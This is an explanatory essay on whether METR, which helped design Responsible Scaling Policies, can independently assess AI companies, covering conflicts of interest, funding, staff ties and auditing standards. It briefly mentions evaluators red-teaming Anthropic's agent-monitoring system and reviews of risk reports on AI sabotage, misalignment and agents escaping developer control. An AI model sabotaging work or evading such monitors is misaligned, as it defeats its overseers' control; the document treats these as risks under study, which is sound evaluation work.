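# Did METR (formerly ARC Evals) compromise its independence by designing Responsible Scaling Policies?

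## What METR designed and what it assesses

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI systems. Until December 2023 it was called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In September 2023 ARC Evals published its account of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In an RSP, an AI company states in advance which abilities in its models would require it to add safeguards or stop. Several companies that later wrote such policies now let METR test their models and read their internal accounts of risk. METR therefore assesses companies that have adopted a scheme it helped to invent, and critics ask whether it can do so fairly.

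Critics who make this complaint often add that METR depends on the companies through money, people and access. That second complaint would apply equally to an assessor that had never designed anything. Whether either complaint is right depends on what ARC Evals designed and what METR judges when it assesses a company.

### The design of September 2023

ARC Evals described the idea in a September 26, 2023 post, now filed as METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. An RSP specifies what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protective measures, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to keep deploying models or making them more capable until those measures improve. "Scaling" here covers any gain in capability, including from better tools, prompting or fine-tuning.

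ARC Evals says a good RSP has five components: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. One example it uses to illustrate how they work together is a language model that could help someone make a bioweapon. In its view, a person with enough biological expertise could probably build such a weapon already, and a future model might give that expertise to people who lack it, for instance by guiding a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols.

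Limits are the specific observations that would show it is, or might well be, unsafe to go further. In its bioweapon example, ARC Evals described the limit only roughly, as "strong capabilities in this area". A company's actual policy has to be more exact. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets one such limit in its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) at AI systems that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

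Protections are the measures a developer needs to contain the danger. For the bioweapon model, the developer needs refusal training, monitoring or usage restrictions that very reliably prevent anyone, inside or outside the company, from getting the model's help with a weapon. The developer also needs security strong enough that no malicious actor can steal the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), since a thief could get round the restrictions.

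Evaluation means testing for early signs of trouble. The developer commits to checking its systems for weapons-relevant abilities promptly enough to leave time to act. ARC Evals acknowledged that this might not work. The science was very new, and the organization did not guarantee that anyone could build tests that reliably detected early warning signs without constantly raising false alarms.

Response is the part that can require a company to give something up. If a model passes the limit before the protections are ready, a developer that cannot prevent misuse must not deploy it, even internally. If the developer cannot secure the weights, it must protect them as well as it can and develop no more models with such abilities until its security is adequate.

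The bioweapon illustration leaves out accountability, but the general description covers it. The developer should keep its commitments, let key stakeholders verify that it has, give third parties a chance to criticise, and avoid changing the policy hastily or opaquely. In the bioweapon case, that would presumably mean letting somebody other than the model's builders see enough of the test results and security arrangements to judge whether the company was right to carry on. Much of METR's current work falls under this component.

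ARC Evals expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks. It presented RSPs as a first step that companies could take themselves, not as a substitute for regulation, and hoped that experience with them would help others develop industry standards, third-party audits and laws.

It also allowed for an exception, because a cautious company might fall behind while reckless ones pressed on. A developer could write in a clause letting it continue past its own limits if it believed that other developers posed an unacceptable danger and it had exhausted other remedies, including intensive advocacy for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

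### From ARC Evals to METR

ARC Evals tested models before it designed policies. Earlier in 2023, it had examined pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for signs that they could acquire resources and copy themselves. The post drew on that research, and its other worked example is a model capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning it can obtain resources, spread and cope with new obstacles on its own.

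Anthropic (2023) put its first RSP into effect on September 19, a week before ARC Evals published its general account. The earlier date does not make Anthropic the originator, since it named ARC Evals' framework as its inspiration. The policy was aimed at catastrophic risks, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by a model. Also on September 19, according to METR's *Updates*, ARC Evals announced that it would leave ARC. It became a standalone nonprofit under the name METR on December 4.

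At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this general type, and four more have joined them since. METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, updated in December 2025, lists twelve companies that had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The March edition also listed twelve, so the number seems to have levelled off during 2025. Most of these companies do not use the name RSP, and METR usually calls all such policies "frontier AI safety policies".

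METR now says it studies leading AI agents to find out whether the companies that build them are heading for a loss of control. It describes its policy work in the past tense, saying it "prototyped" an approach in which developers scale their safeguards according to measured capabilities. Many developers later adopted policies built on that approach. But the policy work has not entirely ended. On its index page, *Published company policies*, METR still offers to support AI companies that are exploring such policies, and it has written example drafts, which it labels as illustrations and not recommendations.

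### What METR judges

METR's oldest line of work is testing what a model can do. Staff get access to a model, usually before release, and measure how well it performs as an agent on a computer. METR (2025) reported such a test, along with a risk assessment, on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release that November. It published summaries of similar evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. In this work, METR assesses the model. A result may matter a good deal under the company's policy, because the policy's limits concern capabilities, but the company decides what to do about it.

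Reviewing a risk report is a different job, in which the company writes its own case about the dangers of its models and METR judges whether the case holds up. The first such review, in October 2025, covered Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which concluded that Anthropic's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on the equivalent document for Claude Opus 4.6, assesses the company's reasoning under headings that include adequacy of information and analytical rigor. In May 2026, METR (2026) did the same for Anthropic's argument about catastrophic risk from models that automate research and development.

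How much such a review can establish depends on what the reviewers see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers who see only the report can find gaps in its logic or claims that need more support, but they have little means of checking the company's facts. Anthropic also supplied extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published about two weeks later.

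Since late 2025 METR has also set out to assess each company "as an entity" rather than a single model, and to gather much of the evidence itself. METR piloted this approach at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk that AI agents working inside those companies might act against their developers' intentions and escape their control.

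METR staff do some of this work inside AI companies. In early 2026, one of them spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, later did the same at OpenAI. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access like that of its own employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. In such work, METR judges how the company uses its models, what effect they have, and whether its controls would stop the models.

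METR's different kinds of assessment can overlap. The R&D acceleration assessment and the November review of Anthropic's report came out on the same day and drew on the same high-access exercise, so METR was judging the company's reasoning and its condition together.

METR's list of publications up to November 2026 includes no review devoted to whether a company complied with its own policy. It is also not obvious that anyone could yet do a full audit of that sort for loss-of-control risk. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worried in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" was premature when companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly verify.

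### Whether the risk reports belong to the RSP

People who say METR compromised its independence usually assume that it assesses companies under RSPs. Whether this is true of Anthropic, whose risk reports METR has reviewed most often, changed in February 2026.

The RSP did not require the pilot report of October 2025, which Bowman and colleagues called practice for obligations that the policy might impose later. The Opus 4.6 report, published on February 10, 2026, came closer to being required. Under the policy then in force, Anthropic had to write a case about misalignment risk once a model crossed a certain threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. But ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgement than the company liked, so it wrote a report anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

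Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy with one that made risk reports compulsory. Under the current version, in force since July 2026, Anthropic must publish one every three to six months. Each must describe the threats considered, the evidence about the models, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The RSP therefore required the reports of February and August 2026, parts of which METR reviewed.

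The policy that requires them has moved some way from the 2023 design. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit to doing the latter alone. It promises to delay development only in certain circumstances, for example when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. ARC Evals had foreseen the problem of competitors, but treated it as grounds for an exception that a company would have to invoke openly, whereas Anthropic's present policy takes competitors' behaviour into account in its ordinary commitments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomed the risk reports for increasing transparency but noted that they still rest largely on self-reporting.

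The policy provides for outside review, the obvious remedy for self-reporting, but less firmly than it provides for the reports themselves. Anthropic says it will work towards regular external review and calls the practice an experiment. It must obtain a review only if it has both concluded that a model crosses its threshold for automated AI research and cut so much from the public report that an outside researcher could not meaningfully judge the conclusions.

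The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from Anthropic's board, can also demand a review. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August report. At least one of METR's reviews of that report, by Jurkovic and colleagues, fell outside the formal procedure. Anthropic could have vetoed it, whereas the procedure lets reviewers publish anything except confidential information.

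The policy also sets minimum rules on reviewers' conflicts of interest. These cover financial interests in Anthropic and close personal relationships with people there, but not a reviewer's role in devising the policy.

Checking compliance is a separate task, for which Anthropic commits to commission a third party about once a year. The reviewer is to assess whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedural commitments, not substantive outcomes. The policy does not name METR or anyone else as the reviewer.

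Reviewing a risk report can still involve assessing how Anthropic interprets its own policy, because each report must discuss whether the company's models have crossed the relevant thresholds. METR took up a question of this kind in November 2026, when it thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold. Under the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the RSP make the final determination.

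## The objection that METR judges its own design, and the replies

Anthropic's conflict-of-interest rules don't cover a reviewer's part in devising the policy, but accountants' rules treat earlier work on the thing under review as a basic threat to fair judgement.

The objection is that METR's reputation depends partly on RSPs turning out to be a good idea, because ARC Evals came up with them, encouraged companies to adopt them and helped Anthropic write the first one. If METR examined a company that had followed its RSP faithfully and was still dangerous, METR would have to report that its own invention had failed. Even honest staff could be slow to look for that result, or quick to blame the company's execution for a fault in the design. Readers of a favourable report would have no good way to tell whether it reflected the company's safety or METR's attachment to RSPs.

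### Self-review and advocacy in auditing

ICAEW's *Code of Ethics* (2026), the rulebook for chartered accountants in England and Wales, defines a self-review threat as the risk that accountants will not properly evaluate their own or a colleague's earlier work when they rely on it for a new judgement. A typical case is an accountant who sets up a client's financial systems and then reports on how well they work. An advocacy threat is the risk that accountants will promote a client's position so far that they lose their objectivity, for instance by lobbying for legislation on the client's behalf.

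The advocacy threat fits METR imperfectly, since ARC Evals was promoting its own idea and not a client's. The "bias threat" described by GAO, the US government's audit office, fits better. It arises when auditors' convictions might lead them to a position that is not objective, and one of GAO's examples is an auditor with strong preconceptions about the aims of the programme under audit. ARC Evals had a conviction about RSPs. In the 2023 post, METR said it thought that widespread adoption of good RSPs would significantly reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, compared with business as usual.

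Under these codes, auditors who identify a threat, which is not itself a finding of bias, have to decide how serious it is, then remove it, reduce it with safeguards or turn down the work. The test is whether a reasonable and informed outsider would still think them capable of objectivity, so even an open-minded auditor can fail by looking compromised. Neither code binds METR, which is not an accountancy firm, but the distinctions are useful because a critic who applies them has to say which earlier work supposedly compromised which later judgement.

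### What ARC Evals did

ARC Evals was open about its part in RSPs. It began the 2023 post by saying it had been "consulting with several parties". A footnote cited public discussions of responsible scaling by a California state senator, a British cabinet minister and Anthropic. ARC Evals credited Paul Christiano, then head of ARC, with much of the intellectual content and design, and Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language. Christiano and Karnofsky were also advisers to ARC Evals. Painter was on METR's staff in January 2026.

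Anthropic's acknowledgements show that ARC Evals helped with the company's own policy as well as publishing the general idea. When Anthropic announced its first RSP, it credited ARC Evals with originating the wider framework and thanked it for help with Anthropic's specific commitments, particularly on testing for autonomous capabilities. Anthropic called ARC Evals' expertise "instrumental" in designing the company's evaluation procedures.

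Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter precautions at each higher level. A model could reach ASL-3 by showing early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic developed its evaluations for this ability in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals. It listed five sample tasks, such as writing a simple worm that would spread to undefended computers. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks. Anthropic also planned to consult ARC on the tasks' difficulty, so that each would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours.

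Anthropic also relied on ARC's testing. To support its view that current models were below ASL-3, it cited an earlier evaluation of autonomous capabilities on which it had collaborated with ARC. So ARC Evals had advised on where to set the threshold and how to measure it, and had supplied some of the evidence that Anthropic's model was below it. This is the closest case in the record to the accountant who reports on a system after setting it up. It differs slightly because Anthropic drew the conclusion about its model, and the testing took place before Anthropic published the threshold.

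While it was still part of ARC, ARC Evals suggested on its home page that it might one day certify companies "in line with voluntary safety standards we propose". It listed Anthropic and OpenAI as current partners on the same page. Such a certifier would have had a severe self-review problem, because it would have written the standard, tested the models and declared the companies adequate. ARC Evals described the idea as preliminary and was not sure it would set standards at all. METR does not seem to have pursued it.

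### Which combinations matter

An organization can publish a general framework, advise a company on its own policy, test a model, or judge whether a policy is adequate. None of these is objectionable alone, but doing certain pairs of them is.

| Earlier act | Later judgement | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework | What a model can do | Weak |
| Publishing a framework | Whether a company's account of its risks holds up | Weak, unless the account depends on whether the framework's approach works |
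| Publishing a framework | Whether a policy of that type is adequate | Moderate |
| Testing a model | Whether the company drew the right conclusion from the test | Moderate |
| Advising on a company's tests | Whether a low score on those tests shows that a model is safe | Strong |
| Advising on a company's policy | Whether that policy is adequate | Strong |

The objection has less force against METR's testing, because whether a model can write a worm has little to do with whether RSPs are a good idea. RSPs depend on reliable tests, so people who believe in RSPs still have some motive to think well of the available ones. But other researchers can dispute a test by running a better one, at least if they can get access to the model.

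Advising a company and then judging the result is much harder to defend. METR could give the job to people who joined after 2023, but this would only partly solve the problem, because GAO treats all the offices of an audit organisation as one when it considers independence. A better safeguard, which both GAO and ICAEW suggest, is to have another organisation do or redo part of the work. For example, METR could go on testing Anthropic's models while somebody who had not worked on the policy judged whether its thresholds were set at the right level.

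Time has also weakened the connection. GAO wants auditors to be independent during the period an audit covers and while they carry it out. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that ARC Evals helped with, and METR's 2026 reviews concerned recent models under a very different version, so the 2023 advice mostly falls outside the period GAO's standard covers. The objection would apply again if METR had advised on the later versions, as its standing offer to companies would allow.

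It is not obvious that a designer will be lenient, though critics tend to assume so. Anthropic's current policy is softer than what ARC Evals proposed, and someone devoted to the original design would presumably judge the company more harshly for this. The risk of leniency is greatest when a company does what the designers wanted and the arrangement still fails.

It can also be good for assessors to have views of their own. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommended that auditors define their own metrics and criteria instead of just validating the approach a company has chosen. Painter and two other METR employees are among the paper's many authors, though authorship did not imply agreement with every claim. The recommendation seems right, because an assessor with no opinion about what a good safety policy contains would have to rely on the company's opinion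 and so would not be independent. This is a decent defence of METR's having published a framework, but a much weaker one of its private advice to Anthropic.

### What the critics of 2023 objected to

RSPs drew a lot of criticism on LessWrong and the EA Forum in the autumn of 2023, but very little of it was about METR judging its own work. One example is *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a dialogue between Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. Habryka objected first to the name, which he thought implied that a company can scale responsibly and that continuing to scale is normal. He preferred "Conditional Pause Commitments". Greenblatt agreed that the name was poor but did not think it mattered very much.

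Habryka's complaint about endorsement is more relevant to this question. Anthropic's RSP was the only real one at the time, and Habryka thought people were confusing it with the ideal version that ARC Evals had in mind. Anthropic had put off defining ASL-4, the level at which the most important decisions would arise. Greenblatt put the chance that Anthropic would produce ASL-4 evaluations and some specific safety measures within two years at roughly 60%, if no model reached ASL-3 in that time. Habryka worried about the other 40%, in which the RSP would have won Anthropic the support of AI safety leaders and then come to nothing.

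Others made a similar complaint based on risk management. In industries such as nuclear power, operators are supposed to decide how much risk is acceptable, search systematically for ways things could go wrong, and estimate how likely each one is. RSPs instead start from particular dangerous capabilities and usually don't estimate the probability of harm. These critics also disliked the exception for companies with reckless competitors, and thought that having an ambitious general framework alongside weaker company policies let companies take credit for ambitions they had not adopted.

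A framework can be bad without its authors being biased, so these criticisms don't amount to an allegation of a conflict of interest, but they do suggest how a conflict might do damage. If companies benefit when people confuse their own RSPs with the ideal one, somebody needs to keep pointing out the difference. Habryka and Greenblatt had little to lose by refusing to endorse a weak policy, but ARC Evals had promoted the concept, wanted more companies to adopt it, and had helped with the only example.

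Some of the hostility was about how ARC Evals had promoted RSPs, which it pitched both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. Several commenters objected to treating RSPs as a sensible middle ground, because doing so assumed that compromise was the right response to a technology that might kill everyone. These commenters were criticizing ARC Evals' advocacy without claiming that it had compromised the organization's assessments.

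In the dialogue, Habryka feared "capture of the AI Safety field by AGI companies", meaning that so many safety researchers would depend on the companies for their careers that few would be free to object later. This worry about employment and influence would have applied even if ARC Evals had never designed anything. Greenblatt named people at ARC Evals among those who would hold Anthropic to account, along with the Long-Term Benefit Trust and some of Anthropic's own staff. Neither asked whether ARC Evals' help with the policy might make that awkward.

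By 2026 critics were alleging a lack of independence outright. They argued that evaluators rely on companies for access, share staff and friends with them, and had designed RSPs for companies to carry out themselves. The design of RSPs was a supporting detail in an argument about evaluators' closeness to companies. Some people replied that expertise is scarce, that former colleagues work on both sides in any regulated industry, and that critics ought to identify particular bad decisions. Others answered that a shared outlook can distort judgement without producing any one decision an outsider could point to. That answer is fair, and it describes the bias threat without using the term.

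### How the defenders replied

ARC Evals first responded by revising a paragraph of its post on October 26, 2023, a month after publication. Readers had worried that the paragraph might suggest that RSPs were a good substitute for regulation, or that a conditional pause was as good as an immediate one even if the world could reliably achieve an immediate one. ARC Evals explained the edit in a footnote, kept the original available and noted that its staff held differing views on both subjects. The revision made its advocacy more modest but did not address whether ARC Evals could judge an RSP fairly.

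The same is true of most of what RSPs' defenders wrote. Greenblatt mostly agreed with a defence that Christiano published, but doubted that RSPs would cut the risk tenfold and thought fivefold more realistic. Other defenders, including at least one person who had helped draft Anthropic's policy, argued that anyone who calls for a pause needs to say what would end it, and that an RSP does this. They also argued that voluntary commitments often prepare the way for regulation, and that companies can revise their own policies faster than an industry can revise a standard. These may be good arguments for RSPs, but an auditor should not certify an accounting system it designed, even if the system is excellent.

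Greenblatt later became more cynical, writing in a note on the dialogue that companies probably would not pause unilaterally and were unlikely to commit in advance to tests they could not game. They could instead promise a review in which a third party examined the evidence, including what the company knew internally, and publicly stated the level of risk. METR's recent reviews look much like this. The change matters for the conflict of interest because replacing fixed tests with a reviewer's judgement gives any preconceptions the reviewer has more influence over the result.

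### Whether it matters that METR is not an auditor

METR's most direct reply is *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a 2024 statement that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight. Its work on GPT-4 and Claude had consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations, all under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally expected the results to inform deployment decisions. Its access had also been inadequate. OpenAI had given it early versions of GPT-4, but not the final version or the ability to fine-tune the model.

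METR said its priority was the science of evaluation, and that it wanted to build methods that governments, companies or other third parties could use. It was talking to companies about becoming a third-party evaluator, but said it would be happy for others to do that job.

All this is a good reason not to treat the 2023 work as a failed audit, but it doesn't show there was no conflict. METR could control what it claimed for its tests but not how companies used them, and Anthropic had already cited the collaboration with ARC as evidence that its model was below ASL-3. The accountancy body ICAEW requires formal independence for audits, reviews and other assurance work, but it expects its members to be objective in all their professional work. By that standard, someone who gives up the title of auditor no longer needs formal independence but is still expected to be objective.

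The statement is also an outdated description of METR. In 2024 METR could say that it had published no verdicts on companies' safety claims and had little access for forming them. It now publishes reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and has staff with access similar to that of employees. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous verification of developers' safety claims, and evaluation against relevant standards, using deep access to non-public information. METR's current work does not fully meet that definition, but it is close enough that readers will rely on it in much the same way, whatever METR calls it.

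Cotra, a METR employee writing in September 2026, had a different reason for avoiding the word. Besides the lack of verifiable claims from companies, Cotra saw no settled methods for measuring loss-of-control risk, and therefore thought that third parties should concentrate on producing evidence, as scientists do, and leave auditing until there are standards to audit against. Three years after ARC Evals had presented RSPs as a step towards audits and regulation, Cotra was saying that the basic prerequisites for a conversation about standards were still missing. Someone determined to protect the reputation of RSPs would probably not have written this.

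Since no standard exists, METR cannot be certifying companies against its own, but it also has to decide for itself what counts as adequate evidence or a serious weakness. An old attachment to its own design could influence those decisions unnoticed.

Cotra proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outsiders would then have to trust only that METR wasn't lying, not that its judgement on difficult scientific questions was sound. Companies would also find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. Cotra cited METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR published an appendix on its methods, though not its prompts or code, and Cotra thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as Cotra could.

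Publishing the evidence answers the self-review objection better than any argument about what to call METR. People who had no part in designing RSPs can then examine the same evidence and disagree, roughly as a second auditor would. This works only to the extent that METR can publish what it saw, which for non-public information depends partly on the company.

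## The objection that METR depends on the companies, and the replies

Some people have doubted METR's independence without mentioning its role in RSPs. After METR separated from ARC in December 2023, a commenter on the EA Forum asked whether METR was meant to be the "independent, external organization" that would evaluate Anthropic's models. The commenter noted that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, had seemingly recommended $1,515,000 for ARC in 2022. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive at the time, was married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. The commenter concluded that METR wasn't really independent, but couldn't see a better-placed organization.

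The argument intensified in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised employee-like access to outside evaluators such as METR and cited bank supervision as a precedent. The newsletter writer Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the two arrangements had almost nothing in common. Bank supervisors work for the government, and banks cannot opt out of supervision. METR had told the press it had about 35 employees, whereas Anthropic employs thousands.

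These are good arguments against the banking comparison, and METR itself had said in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had no role in meaningful oversight. But a small evaluator with no legal powers can still be honest. Gyges's more serious charge is that METR is too close to Anthropic, financially and socially, for outsiders to trust its judgement.

### Free tokens

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it accepts a significant number of free tokens, the units in which companies measure and sell use of their models. It uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges argues that tokens are as good as cash, since they are the main thing these companies sell. METR could make many millions of dollars by reselling its tokens, though Gyges is sure it never would.

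Free Claude tokens are not a gift when METR is using them to test Claude, just as a car is not a gift to the inspector who test-drives it. But several companies have also given METR free access for research that was not part of any particular evaluation. METR would otherwise have to buy those tokens or do less research, so Gyges is right to call them a financial benefit. METR could largely deal with the problem by paying the normal price for whatever it uses outside evaluations, or at least by publishing the value of what it receives.

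Anthropic's own test of independence is that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR does well on the financial part, apart from the tokens companies give it. Operational independence is harder to claim, because nobody can evaluate an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation.

Other evaluators take money from the companies they evaluate. Apollo Research generally charges a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), because it believes its field should work like larger, established industries. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome, as well as any other grants or investments from companies it evaluates. METR's refusal of fees is stricter and means that no company can threaten to take its business elsewhere, though METR still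 needs funding from someone.

### Donors and the route through RAND

METR names many of its donors, including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED that provided METR's first institutional-scale funding), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. This fairly broad base should make METR less afraid of offending any one donor, but its list does not include amounts, so readers cannot tell which donors it could afford to lose.

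METR has also tightened its rules on donations from company employees. It used to be open to them if the donors were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding, which was a high ceiling for an organization that assesses their employers. It now cannot accept any donation made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. The new rule deals with the most obvious problem, but it does not cover former employees who kept their shares, or outside investors.

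Gyges's most complicated argument is about investors and concerns Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Gyges describes it as the main source of charitable money for work on AI and says its primary funders are investors in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy funded ARC while METR was still part of ARC. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, and several prominent METR employees previously held prominent roles at Coefficient.

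Gyges acknowledges that METR seems to have mostly cut the direct financial tie. But Gyges reports that METR's latest funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that Coefficient funded the programme. Gyges admits to having no proof, but thinks it probable that the terms of Coefficient's grant left RAND with very few plausible recipients, perhaps only METR, and that everyone tacitly understood where the money would go.

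A more ordinary explanation is that RAND funded METR because the two had already collaborated on Project Canary, which the Audacious Project backed, and RAND needed no hint from Coefficient. RAND's involvement also makes it harder for Coefficient to punish METR for an unwelcome finding, because Coefficient would have to act through an institution with its own staff and reputation. But if Gyges's figures are right, METR did receive a large sum that came originally from part-owners of Anthropic, whether or not there was any informal agreement.

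In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) makes the same complaint about evaluators generally. The complaint is that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities, and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators were called "Cleaner Futures", and doubts that putting a nonprofit between a company and its evaluator removes the influence.

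Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some of these billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. This reply is better than Bak-Coleman allows, since people who have given their shares away no longer get richer when the price rises. But it is incomplete, because a charity that holds Anthropic shares has more to give away when Anthropic does well, so the organizations it funds have a small interest in Anthropic's success. Nobody has shown that this interest affected anything METR wrote, though such an effect would be very hard to detect.

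### Friends, former colleagues and a board seat

Gyges's case about personal ties rests largely on METR's own earlier disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of the companies' staff. Gyges praises METR's candour but thinks the disclosure understates the problem. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants, which also cover close personal relationships between the managers on each side. Gyges challenges METR to hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. That seems a good idea, since METR's friends and critics are both badly placed to do the review.

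People also move between METR and the companies. Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. Karnofsky, once an adviser to ARC Evals, later joined Anthropic. Former employees know where a company's weak points are likely to be, and some left because they were unhappy with what they saw, but they may also have friends or shares there. Whether they make better or worse assessors therefore depends a good deal on the person, which makes it hard to write a general rule.

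The new position of Paul Christiano, who did much of the design work on RSPs, is more delicate because it involves helping to govern OpenAI, a company that METR assesses. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, put Christiano on its board and on the committee that oversees safety and security across the company. Christiano is also a non-voting observer on the company's own board.

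Curi also reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident is married to Christiano. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had finished. That is a reasonable answer for that investigation, but not for METR's future work on OpenAI. METR could handle that work with a recusal like Christiano's own. As a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Christiano will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

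AI companies and safety officials gave Curi the usual defence that the field is small, and added that people from the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models. Brundage and colleagues warned that banning every expert with ties could leave too few to do the auditing. Scarcity is a good reason for METR to employ former OpenAI staff, but not for assigning them to assess OpenAI soon after they leave, unless nobody else can do the job.

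Curi found that critics had also singled out METR staff and other evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and has long worried about AI. Some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too closely tied to the top companies. The two complaints suggest opposite errors. An evaluator steeped in effective altruism might exaggerate the risk of a catastrophe, while one with friends at Anthropic might be reluctant to blame the company if it caused one. Bak-Coleman treats the complaints as a single problem because the movement's donors have invested in the companies. Even so, critics ought to specify whether they think METR's findings overstate the danger or understate it.

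### METR's policy and the AEF-1 standard

METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its assessments. Under the policy's main test, which Bak-Coleman quotes, staff write down the full details of any potential conflict of interest among the people working on an assessment, and how those people contributed. They then consider whether a reasonable person outside METR would have "materially less trust" in the result after reading all this.

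This is close to the outsider test that accountants use, and it is demanding if staff apply it honestly. It can also cover a friendship, an old job or a donor's investments without a separate rule for each. Its weakness is that METR has to imagine the outsider's view, and people who have worked beside company staff for years may misjudge what a reasonable stranger would accept.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators, issued a more formal standard called AEF-1 in December 2025. It sets minimum conditions for calling an AI evaluation independent, covering independence itself, access and transparency. Another evaluator founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. METR staff contributed to the standard, and METR used it for the *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. METR therefore helped write the standard it uses to show its independence. This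 is a smaller version of the problem with RSPs, although AEF-1 also had authors from outside METR.

AEF-1 requires that the company under evaluation have no organizational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator clearly disclose potential conflicts. Evaluators fill in an accompanying checklist, where one question is whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for" the company or its direct competitors.

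Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that this question misses most of the employment conflicts that matter. An evaluator could truthfully answer "No" despite having left the company last month, just finished consulting for it, or received a job offer from it. Disclosure rules in other fields cover a longer period. The journal *PNAS*, for example, counts competing interests from the 48 months before a paper was submitted.

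Two of Bak-Coleman's examples come from METR. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist does not list his recent employment there. In the other example, METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR recorded "No" for simultaneous employment although one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

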